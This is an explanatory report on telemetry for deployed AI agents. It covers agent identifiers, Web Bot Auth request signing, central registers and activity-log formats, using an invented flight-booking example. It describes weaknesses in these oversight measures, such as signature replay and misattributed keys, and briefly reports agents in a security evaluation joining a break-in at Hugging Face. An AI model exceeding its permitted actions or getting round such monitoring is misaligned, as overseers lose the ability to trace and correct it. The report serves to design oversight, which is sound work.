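# Telemetry proposals for deployed AI agents and who would hold the data

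## AI agents in use and who can see what they do

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, with little human supervision, by using ordinary software such as a search engine, a calendar or an airline's booking page. Telemetry is data that software records automatically and sends to someone who can analyse it, as a jet engine sends its temperature to the manufacturer during a flight. Agent telemetry describes what deployed agents are and what they do. An agent's work usually runs through several companies' systems, and each company keeps records, if any, of only its own part.

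*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls language models "copilots", which produce content on request, and agents "autopilots", which act towards a goal on a user's behalf. An early commercial agent was OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. The language model inside such a product only produces text. The software around it, known as scaffolding, sends it the goal, carries out the action its reply specifies, and sends back the result with the next call, repeating these last two steps until the task ends.

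OpenAI said at its developer conference in September 2026 that Codex, its agent for coding and office work, and ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million weekly users, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). There are probably more agents than users, since more than a tenth of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026).

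Agents' actions are harder to count. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Tools that change something, by editing a file, sending an email or moving money, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. But Stein estimated use from download counts and could not observe whether agents then called the tools. OpenAI can count agents' actions far more exactly, but only in its own products.

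### The parties to one flight booking

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, describes the parties involved with an agent. The user gives it instructions. A developer builds the model or another main part, such as the scaffolding, so one agent can have several developers. The deployer runs the agent and either offers it to users or uses it in its own business. A tool provider operates a website, service or software interface that the agent uses, and a compute provider supplies the machines the agent runs on.

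In an invented example, Ana, in Lisbon, asks a travel start-up's agent to buy her a return flight to Oslo in the second week of May for under 300 euros. The start-up wrote the scaffolding, and rents the model from an AI company and its servers from a cloud company. Over six minutes, the scaffolding calls the model 40 times. Twenty-seven of the replies only plan the next step or compare fares. Twelve contain a tool request: two to Ana's calendar, six to a fare-comparison service and four to the airline's website. The remaining reply contains an instruction to pay, and a payment company charges Ana's card.

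| Party | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User (Ana) | Her request, the ticket, the charge, and any account of the steps that the start-up shows her | Most of the 40 calls, including the fares that the agent found and dropped |
| Deployer (the start-up) | All 40 calls, the 12 tool requests with their results, and the payment instruction | What happens inside the airline's and the fare service's systems; other companies' agents looking for the same seats |
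| Model developer (the AI company) | The text of the 40 calls, mixed in with calls from its other customers | Which calls make up one booking; whether the payment was real |
| Tool provider (the airline) | Four requests to its website and a sale | Ana's instruction, the other eight requests, and quite possibly the fact that an agent was involved |
| Tool provider (the payment company) | One charge, with its amount, merchant and card | Nearly everything before the charge |
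| Compute provider (the cloud company) | How much computing and network traffic the start-up uses | In the ordinary case, what any of it is for |

The model developer's row reflects the difficulty of grouping calls into tasks, even though all 40 calls pass through the developer's systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes this difficulty. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through its public interface. It could not reliably join separate requests into sessions. It also could not determine whether the financial trades in the data were executed, and some may have been simulated. A late call often includes much of the earlier conversation, so a developer who read Ana's fortieth call would learn a good deal about her trip, but sorting millions of calls into trips is hard. Anthropic can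 follow a whole task from start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it is both the developer and the deployer.

The deployer has the widest view, at least of its own agents, but it may not keep what it sees. Chan and colleagues point out that a deployer may choose not to store inputs, out of respect for users' privacy. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. They argue that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool request would be impractically expensive, and that even a bank willing to pay would find the data scattered among companies that don't share it.

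Much of the table matches real products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. Ten gave users a detailed trace of the agent's actions, and another six showed summarised reasoning without the tool calls. For 21 agents, the survey found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Some of those agents may do so anyway, since the survey didn't test behaviour. The division of roles also varies between products. OpenAI supplies the model and scaffolding for its ChatGPT Agent and runs it, while HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build agents on OpenAI's models. Those businesses can't inspect the model, and they may use their agents in ways HubSpot can't anticipate.

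There may also be no separate deployer. If Ana downloads a model and runs the agent on her own computer, the table's rows for the start-up and the AI company no longer apply, and the tool providers are the only outsiders who see anything. If she rented a machine to run it instead, the cloud company would also see a little.

### Why watch agents after release

Chan and colleagues call what is missing here visibility, which they define as "information about where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". In Ana's case, the "where" is consumer travel, the "why" is her trip, the "how" is the model with its scaffolding and tools, and the "by whom" is Ana and the start-up. The start-up could supply all four for this booking, and the airline could perhaps supply the first. A regulator who wanted to know how many such bookings agents make in a year isn't in the table and would have to ask for that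 information.

Chan and colleagues' main objection to relying only on testing before release is that people often use a different system from the one the developer tested. Deployers and users train a model further, connect it to new tools, or write scaffolding that makes it better at pursuing goals. Two copies of the same system can behave differently because they have different tools and instructions. The AI company in the example may have tested its model carefully, but never with access to Ana's calendar and card. Chan and colleagues also count an agent as deployed when an organisation uses it only internally, and they single out banks and cloud companies that build agents for themselves. Outsiders have little chance of testing those agents before or after release.

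People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newcomers to Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, which suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A laboratory test before release could hardly have shown this, since nobody had yet used the product for 750 sessions. The data come from one product whose users mostly write software, so the percentages may not carry over to travel or banking, though users there probably also change how they supervise agents.

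Some people would rather constrain agents than monitor them, by confining each one to a sealed-off environment (a "sandbox") or limiting what it can do. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such limits matter but argue that they work only against failures that somebody predicted. That seems right, but it also applies to some monitoring, because an automatic check that runs while the agent acts can flag only what it can recognise at that moment. Stored records have an advantage over both because investigators can later search them for patterns that nobody had thought of when the agent acted.

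### Effects that appear only across many agents

Even a perfect record of one agent would omit some important information. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens applicants, interviews them and makes the hiring decision. Bias in its choices could be hard to identify within one company and become apparent only when hiring is compared across many companies. A record of one agent could also fail to reveal price collusion, which by definition involves a group.

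A fault in one model can also affect many companies' agents at once. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. If an update to one of these caused agents to read 05/06 as the fifth of June where the airline means the sixth of May, agents at hundreds of travel companies would start booking flights in the wrong month on the same morning, but each company would see only a handful of complaints.

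Agents can also react to one another. If thousands of them search for the same cheap fare, and the airline's pricing software treats more searches as more demand, the price goes up and the agents search again. Chan and colleagues compare this feedback to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs destabilised the US stock market. Stein describes a possible "agent bank run", in which many financial agents withdraw money at once. In March 2026, Stein wrote that such structural harms were mostly theoretical. They have been less theoretical since July, when several hundred OpenAI agents in a security evaluation took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

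### Simulating many agents

An ecosystem simulation is a computer model of many agents, people and services interacting, which researchers use to study effects that no single agent shows. A simulation of the fare example would contain several thousand travellers' agents and a few airlines, each following rules for searching, buying and setting prices. Researchers would run it to see when prices or traffic get out of control. Chan and colleagues mention using agents' records in a related way, to model how a malfunction might spread through a network of agents. Any such model contains quantities that its builder doesn't know, such as how often an agent retries a failed search. Calibration means setting these quantities so that the simulation's output matches observed data.

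Without field data, a simulation's output may reflect little more than its builder's guesses. Suppose an agent's search of an airline's website fails with probability *p*, and each failure sets off *r* new searches. One original search then leads to an average of 1 + *pr* + (*pr*)² + … searches, which adds up to 1/(1 − *pr*) as long as *pr* is below 1. With *p* at 0.3, one retry per failure gives about 1.4 searches and three retries give 10. With four retries the sum has no limit, and in practice the website goes down. The researcher can't learn from the program which number of retries is right. Matching one observed total isn't enough either. If airlines report two searches for every original one, that fits a failure rate of 0.5 with one retry and a failure rate of 0.25 with two retries equally well. On a day when 60% of searches fail, the first version predicts 2.5 searches for every original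 one and the second predicts a collapse. To tell them apart, somebody has to record how often searches fail and what the agents do next.

### Four kinds of proposal

There are four main kinds of proposal for getting such records, and Chan and colleagues assess versions of the first three. Agent identifiers are marks or credentials that show a counterparty, such as the airline, that an agent is involved. Stronger forms also show which agent it is and who is responsible for it. Activity logs are records of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions, which an investigator could later use to reconstruct Ana's booking. Real-time monitoring means checking what agents do as they do it, so that someone can step in. Usage disclosure, which belongs with monitoring, means telling counterparties, regulators or the public that agents are in use, how many there are and what they do. Incident reports describe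 events in which an agent caused harm or broke a limit, and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't.

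## Agent identifiers

The airline that sold Ana her ticket may well not have known that software had picked it. The start-up that runs the agent could add an agent identifier to each request, so that the airline could recognize the agent's requests and count them, slow them down or refuse them. If the agent started booking flights in the wrong month, the airline would know which company to call.

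### What an identifier could contain

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues divide the design of an identifier into three choices. One is which outputs carry it. An image could carry a watermark, though a determined user may be able to remove it. A request to a website could carry an extra header, which is a line of text sent ahead of the content. Ana's payment probably merits an identifier because it transfers money, whereas a request for computing power might merit one only above a certain size.

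Someone also has to decide who can see the identifier. For Ana's payment, that could be her bank, the airline, the payment company or any combination of them. Other agents may also need to see it for anyone to spot problems that arise between agents.

An identifier can name a particular agent or only indicate that some agent took part. The general kind is enough to comply with a law that requires bots to disclose themselves, or to roughly count agent traffic. An investigator trying to find which agent charged a customer's card twice needs the specific kind, which is harder to build because it may take cryptography to prove where the agent came from.

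An identifier is more useful when it links to further information, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card. The card would describe the underlying system, including its test results and past incidents. It would also give this particular agent's goal, tools and permissions, and say whether a person or another agent started it. The card could also list the people and companies involved, from the user to the compute provider. A regulator that received complaints about an agent running a financial scam could take the identifier from the transactions, look up the card, and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. A full card for Ana's agent would also reveal a lot about Ana, and Chan and colleagues think the amount of detail should rise with the risk of the activity.

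### One ID for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, meaning one user and one history of interaction, or roughly a single chat session. An ID for the model alone would not be enough, since an attacker may hijack one session and leave the others untouched. The paper compares these IDs to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up both the maintenance history of a particular Boeing 747 and what is known about 747s in general.

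In one scenario, an agent that recommends films and products starts to malfunction, flooding discussion forums and sending broken requests to other services. Each service can block the agent by cancelling its access key, but the agent can still move on to the next service, and nobody can tell that the same agent is causing problems on five sites. If the agent had an ID, the deployer would receive five complaints about the same instance and could stop it.

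The airline can rely on an ID only if the ID arrives unaltered, comes from its claimed author, and belongs to the agent presenting it, and if the airline trusts that author. Cryptography can help with all of these except trust. Even a genuine ID is worthless if a scammer's agent can present it as its own, just as a real passport is worthless if nobody compares the photograph with the face.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest that an ID could also carry an identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company whose identity has been checked. They compare this to a licence plate, which links a car to a driver without displaying the driver's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only in defined cases, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Existing logins already do some of this. If Ana's agent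 signs in to her airline account, the airline knows whose booking it is. But no comparable system exists for two agents that deal directly with each other, or for cases where someone other than the user, such as an insurer, takes responsibility for an agent.

The other addition is certification, in which somebody makes a claim about an agent that a counterparty can verify and that can later be revoked. A certificate could state which tools an agent has, how much it may do without asking a person, or how it handles sensitive data. If Ana's agent had to send her passport number to a hotel's agent, it might first require a certificate that the hotel's agent deletes such numbers after use.

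Certification looks like the weaker of these two ideas at present. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will never break a given rule, and checking some other claims, such as that no attacker has slipped instructions into the conversation, may require reading the whole conversation. Certifiers can also be careless. Chan and colleagues describe TrustArc, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and cite evidence that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. They also leave open when to revoke a certificate. A claim about how an agent will behave may well become less reliable the longer the agent runs, so a certificate issued at the start of a month-long task could become outdated even if no one has done anything wrong.

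### How a website checks a signed request

Most of this has only been proposed, but one simpler kind of identifier is already in use. Bots have long sent a User-Agent header, a short text that names the software making a request. Anyone can copy this text, so if the start-up's agent sends "TravelAgent/1.0", a ticket tout's program can send the same header and the airline can't tell them apart. Network addresses are not much better, because cloud companies share them between customers and reassign them.

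The Web Bot Auth protocol replaces the copied text with a signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out its current draft. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

1. The start-up generates a pair of keys. Its software signs with the private key, which it keeps secret. It publishes the public key, with which anyone can check a signature but nobody can make one, in a file at a fixed address on its own website. The protocol doesn't require it to register anywhere else, although Cloudflare asks operators to register the file before it treats their traffic as verified.
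2. When the agent searches for a fare, the start-up's software compiles a short list: the airline's domain name, the address of the key file, the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the public key and a tag that identifies the protocol. It signs this list with the private key.
3. The request goes to the airline with three extra headers, which hold the signature, a description of what it covers, and the address of the key file.
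4. The airline's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that sits in front of it, looks up that address. If it has no copy of the key file, it fetches one. It then selects the key that matches the fingerprint.
5. The server checks the signature against the request it has received and makes sure that it hasn't expired. If everything fits, it can attribute the request to the address of the key file, and log, limit or block that address from then on.

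The ticket tout can still copy the format of all three headers, but without the private key it can't produce a new signature that passes the last step.

A signature that covers only the airline's domain name fits any request to that airline, so someone who obtained the signature on Ana's fare search could attach it to a different request until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before. The signer can also make the signature cover the exact page requested, which greatly limits its reuse.

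A subtler attack exploits step 4. Suppose the tout publishes its own key on its website, and the airline's server stores that key under its fingerprint alone. The tout then sends a request that gives the start-up's address but carries the tout's signature. The server finds the matching key and accepts the signature, and the start-up gets the blame. The start-up could not detect this, because the server never fetched the start-up's key file. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to store each key together with the address it came from.

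The draft has no way to revoke a key. A start-up that discovers its key was stolen can only remove the key from its file and wait for each website to refresh its copy. The example file in the draft lets websites keep a copy for a day, so the thief could continue making bookings for up to a day.

A valid signature shows only that whoever signed the request held a key from that address. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) makes the same complaint about the whole effort to identify agents on the web, arguing that a site learns who is making a request but not whether to allow it.

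The identifier is also less specific than the IDs in the research proposals, since it typically identifies a company's service rather than a single agent. Google's requests, for example, all use one Google address as their identifier. Amazon's service for running agents signs its browser traffic with one key, although Amazon plans separate keys for its customers. With the signature alone, the airline could count the start-up's requests but could not tell whether a thousand searches came from a thousand travellers or from one broken agent.

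### Where the standards work stands

Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025 and began using it within two months. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols, has moved more slowly. It approved a working group in October 2025, but at the group's meeting in Montréal the next month, several engineers asked what problem the drafts were meant to solve. The minutes from the IETF (2025) show that one participant expected the overall effect on the web to be negative and another warned that anyone could host somebody else's public key at their own address. The chairs postponed the detailed proposals to discuss the purpose first. To address the warning about keys, the current draft recommends that the key file itself carry signatures proving that its publisher holds the private keys.

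The IETF group's charter set April 2026 as the date for sending a finished specification to the IETF's approving committee, but the group did not adopt the text as a working draft until 1 September 2026. That draft expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it, and its content can still change.

Some companies have already adopted signing. Rijo lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent among the agents that sign their requests, and Visa and Mastercard have built schemes for agents' card payments on the same foundation. Google is more cautious. It calls its signing experimental, signs only some of its requests, and advises websites to keep relying mainly on network address checks.

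*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes how identifying agents came up repeatedly in several groups at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. One of these groups maintains OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an app access to a calendar without handing over a password. It had held a series of online meetings in September on whether its old assumptions hold when software acts with less human involvement (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). In San Francisco, it met jointly with a group that works on identities for running software, and they discussed how loosely existing standards distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. A separate exploratory session covered tracing delegation, meaning who gave an agent its authority and what the agent then did with it.

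Many organisations besides the IETF work in the field. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names W3C (the web standards body), ISO, the IEEE, the OpenID Foundation and the UN's telecommunications agency, among others. She finds less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect.

### Central registers

Under Web Bot Auth, a company creates its own identifier by publishing a file. China's GB/Z 185-2026 series of standards instead provides for identity codes that are allocated centrally, one per agent, and can be suspended or revoked. The GB/Z prefix means that the standards are voluntary guidance, but there is a plan to make the identity-code standard mandatory. In the United States, the AI AGENT Act would also rely on registration, in this case with the Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer-protection and competition regulator.

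A central register has some advantages over scattered key files. If an agent misbehaves or someone steals its registration code, one decision can invalidate the code everywhere, provided that services check the register often enough. A regulator could also learn roughly how many agents are in operation, which no one can work out from key files. But a registration code is as easy to copy as a User-Agent header unless the agent can also prove with a signature that the code belongs to it, so a working system would probably need both registration and signatures. A register also gives power to whoever runs it, especially if agents can't operate without a valid code.

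### What counts as one agent

A rule of one code per agent assumes that people can agree on where one agent ends and the next begins. That is simple for aircraft but harder for software. Suppose Ana's agent starts three sub-agents, each searching one airline. Ana doesn't like the flight they find, so she presses a button for a different answer, which the original agent produces without further searches.

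Ana would say she had used one agent, but the definition in *IDs for AI Systems* gives five instances: the original, the three sub-agents and the new branch that began when she pressed the button. If the airlines relied on the start-up's signature, they would not see separate agents, only more requests from a company with many customers. If the sub-agents made 12 searches between them, the average would be 12 per agent by Ana's count and 2.4 by the paper's definition. Both counts are valid, but a researcher who combined figures from two companies with different definitions could be out by a factor of five.

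**Copies.** Software can duplicate an agent in the middle of a task, and the two copies then act independently. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues propose giving each copy its own ID, linked to the common ancestor, so that someone who deals with one copy can find out about earlier incidents. A saved session that a user reopens would keep its old ID, because its history still applies. If several instances combine into one, the result would get a new ID linked to its parts. The deployer can assign these IDs and links only if it can detect the copying, reopening or combining. A user who pastes the text of an old session into a new one creates a copy that the deployer may never connect to the original. The deployer could look for such copies by comparing a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high.

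Sub-agents can hide who is responsible for an action. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user whose agent runs a telephone scam by creating sub-agents, possibly with several different deployers, and having each of them call victims. If every sub-agent's ID links to its parent, the police can trace one call record back to the user, but the trail may end at any deployer that doesn't issue IDs. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could often identify the user from network addresses, with more time and effort. When the paper appeared, there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent, so the links depended on deployers that ran the software and chose to record them.

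An identifier that changed whenever the model did could help trace an error, such as misread flight dates, to the update that caused it. Chan and colleagues propose an ID with two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The system part would change with the underlying model. If a customer trained a version further, that version would get a new system part that pointed back to the original.

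Signed requests do not show when an agent has been updated. They let a website recognise the same party over time, and the address of the key file stays the same even when the company replaces its keys. On the morning of the faulty update, the airline would see the same identifier as the day before. The start-up might not know about the update either, since it only rents the model. Chan and colleagues suggest that in a chain like this, the start-up should pass on the AI company's ID along with its own. Even then, the information behind an ID can fall out of date. They note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system's safety testing.

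**Agents on private hardware.** When someone runs an agent on their own computer, no deployer exists to issue it an ID. Chan and colleagues leave the details to future work but suggest a possible model in Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free security certificates. Without something similar, people who run their own agents could lose access to services that require IDs, or would have to go through a company. Web Bot Auth is easier for individuals in one respect, because anyone with a website can publish a key file, but the agent's identifier is then its owner's web address. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to a specific person, because they make that person trackable, and recommend keys that represent a role or a company. That advice is hard to follow for someone who runs a single agent at home.

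**Unregistered agents.** Web Bot Auth does not require agents to sign their requests, and an operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major say the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. They also say that a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person, an ordinary program or an agent.

Counting signatures gives only a minimum for agent traffic, because some agents may not sign their requests. If an airline receives 10,000 requests in an hour, and 3,000 carry signatures from companies known to run agents, then agents sent between 3,000 and 10,000 of them. Narrowing that range would require wider adoption of signatures or another way to tell people from software; better cryptography wouldn't help. Puzzles meant to stop bots are increasingly unreliable for this purpose. Chan and colleagues, in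 *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest separate channels for agents, with simpler pages or higher request limits. These would give agents a reason to use the channels, where a service could more easily ask for an ID.

A service could also refuse unsigned traffic altogether, which worries the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) accepts that aggressive bots strain websites and that the working group's effort to protect sites from them is worthwhile. But the EFF argues that once sites can identify bots reliably, they can admit only those on an approved list and shut out competitors, dissidents, researchers, archivists and anyone who hasn't paid. Meunier and Major reply, in effect, that their draft neither asks sites to treat unsigned requests differently nor gives them a reason to. That is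 true of the text, but a site may already have a commercial reason to exclude some agents, such as those that compare prices. *IDs for AI Systems* takes a middle position, in which services could limit how fast agents without IDs make requests but should still let them in.

### Whether identifying the agent identifies the user

An agent that does much of a person's shopping, travel and correspondence leaves a record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues acknowledged in *Visibility into AI Agents* that information about agents could amount to information about their users, and that it may be easier to collect than information about people because a few deployers handle much of it. Governments and deployers could abuse this information.

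Flanagan argues that agents can expose more than web browsing does. A browsing history might show that someone looked at several airlines, while her instructions to an agent might show that she needs a flight that suits a medical condition, fits her budget, and arrives in time for a job interview her employer doesn't know about. No single company in the transaction needs all of this information, but a shared identifier could allow someone to combine it.

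This can happen even if the ID doesn't contain Ana's name. *IDs for AI Systems* compares the danger to that of cookies, the small files that advertisers use to follow people from site to site. Months of an agent's activity under one ID would create a profile that businesses could use to influence the agent's purchases and political campaigns could use to reach its user. Services might also start to rank users by their agents' records and turn some away unfairly.

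One reply is that the identifier can name only the company, in this case the start-up. The airline then learns nothing new about Ana, who is one of the start-up's many customers. This protects her well while the start-up is large and the identifier stays vague, but it leaves out much of what an investigator would want to know.

Another option is to keep the user's identity but restrict access to it. The start-up or an intermediary would know that a given ID belongs to Ana and would disclose this only for a good reason, such as a court order. Different parties could also see different parts of the ID. This approach preserves accountability, but it creates a database that attackers could steal or a government could demand. It also relies on everyone who legitimately receives a name not to pass it on.

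A third group of engineers would rather not identify agents at all where the problem is only excess traffic. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that bots do harm because they operate at scale, so a site can stop abuse without knowing who anyone is. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted bots, and limit how many requests they make, without tying any request to a specific sender. Rescorla was among those who had asked the Montréal meeting to define the problem first. The definition mattered because an anonymous system is enough for a site that wants to stay online, but not for a regulator who wants to know whose agent ran a scam.

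Flanagan draws a related distinction between identity and authority. The airline may need proof that the agent is allowed to spend 300 euros, but it doesn't necessarily need to know who allowed it. Proving authority without revealing identity seems the most promising approach for everyday purchases, though an airline is an awkward example because it has to put a name on the ticket anyway.

Some conflict between privacy and traceability will remain whichever method people choose. Meunier and Major advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers because they make tracking easier. An identifier that changed from one service to the next would protect Ana even better, but nobody could match the agent that queried the fare service with the one that bought the ticket, or notice that the same faulty agent was causing trouble on five sites. *IDs for AI Systems* therefore recommends limited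 experiments, and would concentrate requirements on settings where an agent can do the most damage, such as large financial transactions and contact with real people.

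## Activity logs

Suppose Ana's ticket is for the wrong month. An agent identifier would lead the airline to the start-up, but nobody could work out why the agent chose that date without an activity log of what it read and did. Chan and colleagues note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that much of the software for building agents already logs some actions. The open questions are how much detail companies should record, how long they should keep the logs, and whether anyone else can rely on them.

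### What a log can hold

Most logs start with the model's input and output text, its exact version, and each tool request with its result. Some agents also have a memory, meaning notes they save in one session and read in another. If Ana's agent had saved a note that she writes dates with the day first, a log of memory reads would show whether that note influenced the booking. A log can also record the agent's permissions, any approval by a person, and changes such as a new tool or a model update.

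Messages between agents matter most for problems that involve several agents, such as price collusion. To detect it, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends logging agents' messages, bids, prices, tool requests, and shared-memory reads and writes, since agents could pass signals through several of these channels. Even a full log may not show whether agents colluded, because agents with similar training can set similar prices without coordinating.

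A complete log of Ana's booking would have 68 records: 40 for the model calls, 24 for the 12 tool requests and their results, two for the payment instruction and its result, and two for the start and end of the task. Record 66, the payment instruction, might look like this:

| Field | Value | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 66 | Finding gaps in the sequence |
| Time | 10:05:41.220 UTC | Putting events in order |
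| Task identifier | 7f3a91c2 | Finding the other records of this booking |
| Agent | Start-up's travel agent, version 3.2, Ana's instance | Finding who answers for it, and other agents with the same software |
| Model version | Full name and release date of the rented model | Checking whether an update came just before the error |
| Event type | Tool request | Separating actions from planning |
| Tool | Payment company's card service | Knowing whose log to ask for next |
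| Input | €284.60 to the airline; Lisbon–Oslo, out 5 October, back 5 December | Comparing the purchase with Ana's request |
| Permission | Up to €300 for this task | Checking whether the agent broke a limit |
| Human approval | None requested | Learning that nobody checked the dates |
| Hash of record 65 | 9c41… | Detecting later changes to the log |

If an agent paid for a flight with the wrong dates, an investigator would look at records from before the payment. One might show that the agent entered 10/05 for 10 May on a website that expects the month first. The airline's log could then show how many other agents had made the same mistake. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that a deployer's log may be more useful for learning how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and a tool provider's log for learning what effects the tool had. The airline also has its own reasons to keep a log,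 such as preventing abuse and fixing a confusing date field.

### Joining records from several companies

The simplest way to connect these logs is a shared task identifier. When Ana makes her request, the start-up's software generates a long random number and sends it with every tool request. The other companies copy the number into their logs. W3C already maintains a standard header for this purpose in web services, called traceparent. It contains one number for the whole task, another for the step that sent the request, and a flag showing whether the sender is keeping a record. If the start-up generates a new number for each task, the companies can link their records of one trip without linking all of Ana's trips to each other.

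An investigator who has collected the records also needs to put them in order, which is difficult when clocks disagree. Suppose the start-up's log has a request leaving at 10:02:05.0 (*t*₁) and the answer returning at 10:02:05.5 (*t*₄). The airline's log has the request arriving at 10:02:03.1 (*t*₂) and the answer leaving at 10:02:03.4 (*t*₃), so the airline appears to have answered before anyone asked. If the messages took equally long in both directions, the airline's clock differs from the start-up's by

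((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2 = (−1.9 − 2.1) / 2 = −2.0 seconds.

The investigator can add two seconds to the airline's times and sort the records again.

This correction works only if the investigator knows which airline record belongs to which request. If the airline dropped the identifier, the investigator would have to match records by time and content. An airline that receives 10,000 requests an hour gets about 2.8 a second. If the two companies' clocks may be two seconds apart in either direction, about 11 requests fall within the window for each entry in the start-up's log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a log format proposed to the IETF, would require an alert whenever a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. If both companies stayed within that limit, only about one request would fall within the window by chance, ignoring network delays. But when a cheap fare appears,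 several agents may send identical searches within a fraction of a second.

The loss is greater when a company in the middle drops the identifier. If the fare-comparison service queries 20 airlines for Ana's agent without passing the identifier on, none of the 20 can record it. Sub-agents create a similar risk. Sharif's format gives each parallel sub-agent its own session and requires the parent's log to point to that session, so losing the parent's log would leave the sub-agents' records unconnected.

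### Three log formats

Records with a common identifier are still hard to combine if every company names and arranges its fields differently. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore call for a shared format covering at least which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many companies use to find faults in their web services, offers part of this. It represents a task as a "trace" made up of timed steps called "spans". Ana's booking would be one trace with a span for each model call and tool request, nested to show which step started which. The project's conventions for AI agents standardise the names of fields such as the model, agent, tool and amount of text processed. Recording the text itself is optional.

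Two drafts submitted to the IETF in early 2026 put more emphasis on evidence that outsiders can check. Sharif's draft has 11 mandatory fields and seven event types, including tool requests, decisions, delegation to another agent and escalation to a person. The log stores hashes of inputs and outputs, which are short codes computed from the text, and the draft forbids storing the text itself. In its example, an agent transfers 500 pounds in a session of six records that lasts 1.2 seconds. An auditor could see that the sanctions check came back clear and that the agent approved the payment with a confidence of 0.97, but not whose name the agent checked or how it reasoned.

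*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a record format that can hold the full text of messages, tool requests, results and the model's reasoning. The operator signs the record. Some fields, such as the code repository and working folder, suit coding agents better than AI travel agents. The reasoning is the least dependable part of the record. Some model developers encrypt it, so the deployer may be storing text it can't read, and visible reasoning may differ from the process that produced the action.

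| | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Agent Audit Trail | Verifiable Agent Conversation Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Finding faults and slow steps | Auditing with little personal data | Replaying and auditing a conversation |
| Text of prompts and results | Optional | Hashes only | Full text, where available |
| Links between records | Trace identifier that travels with requests | Session identifiers and links to sub-agents' sessions | Session identifier and links between entries |
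| Protection against changes | None in the conventions themselves | Hash chain, optional signatures | Signature over the record |

A log that contained only hashes would be of limited use in investigating Ana's wrong dates. It could confirm that a copy of the request was genuine, but if the start-up had deleted the text, nobody could recover the dates from the log. Sharif allows companies to keep the text in a separate system, and an investigation would then depend on that system. A company could also combine formats, using OpenTelemetry to pass identifiers between services and one of the others for long-term records. Neither draft is an IETF standard. Both were first versions by individual contributors, with expiry dates in August and September 2026.

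### What a hash chain proves

A company that expects blame for an error has a reason to edit its log. Hash chaining is meant to expose such edits. A hash function turns any data into a short string, which has 64 characters with the widely used SHA-256 function. The same data always produce the same string, even a tiny change produces a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same string. Under Sharif's format, the start-up would chain the records of Ana's booking as follows:

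1. Its software writes record 1, which marks the start of the task. The field for the previous record's hash is empty.
2. It converts record 1 to a standard layout, so that any computer with the same data gets the same result, and computes the hash.
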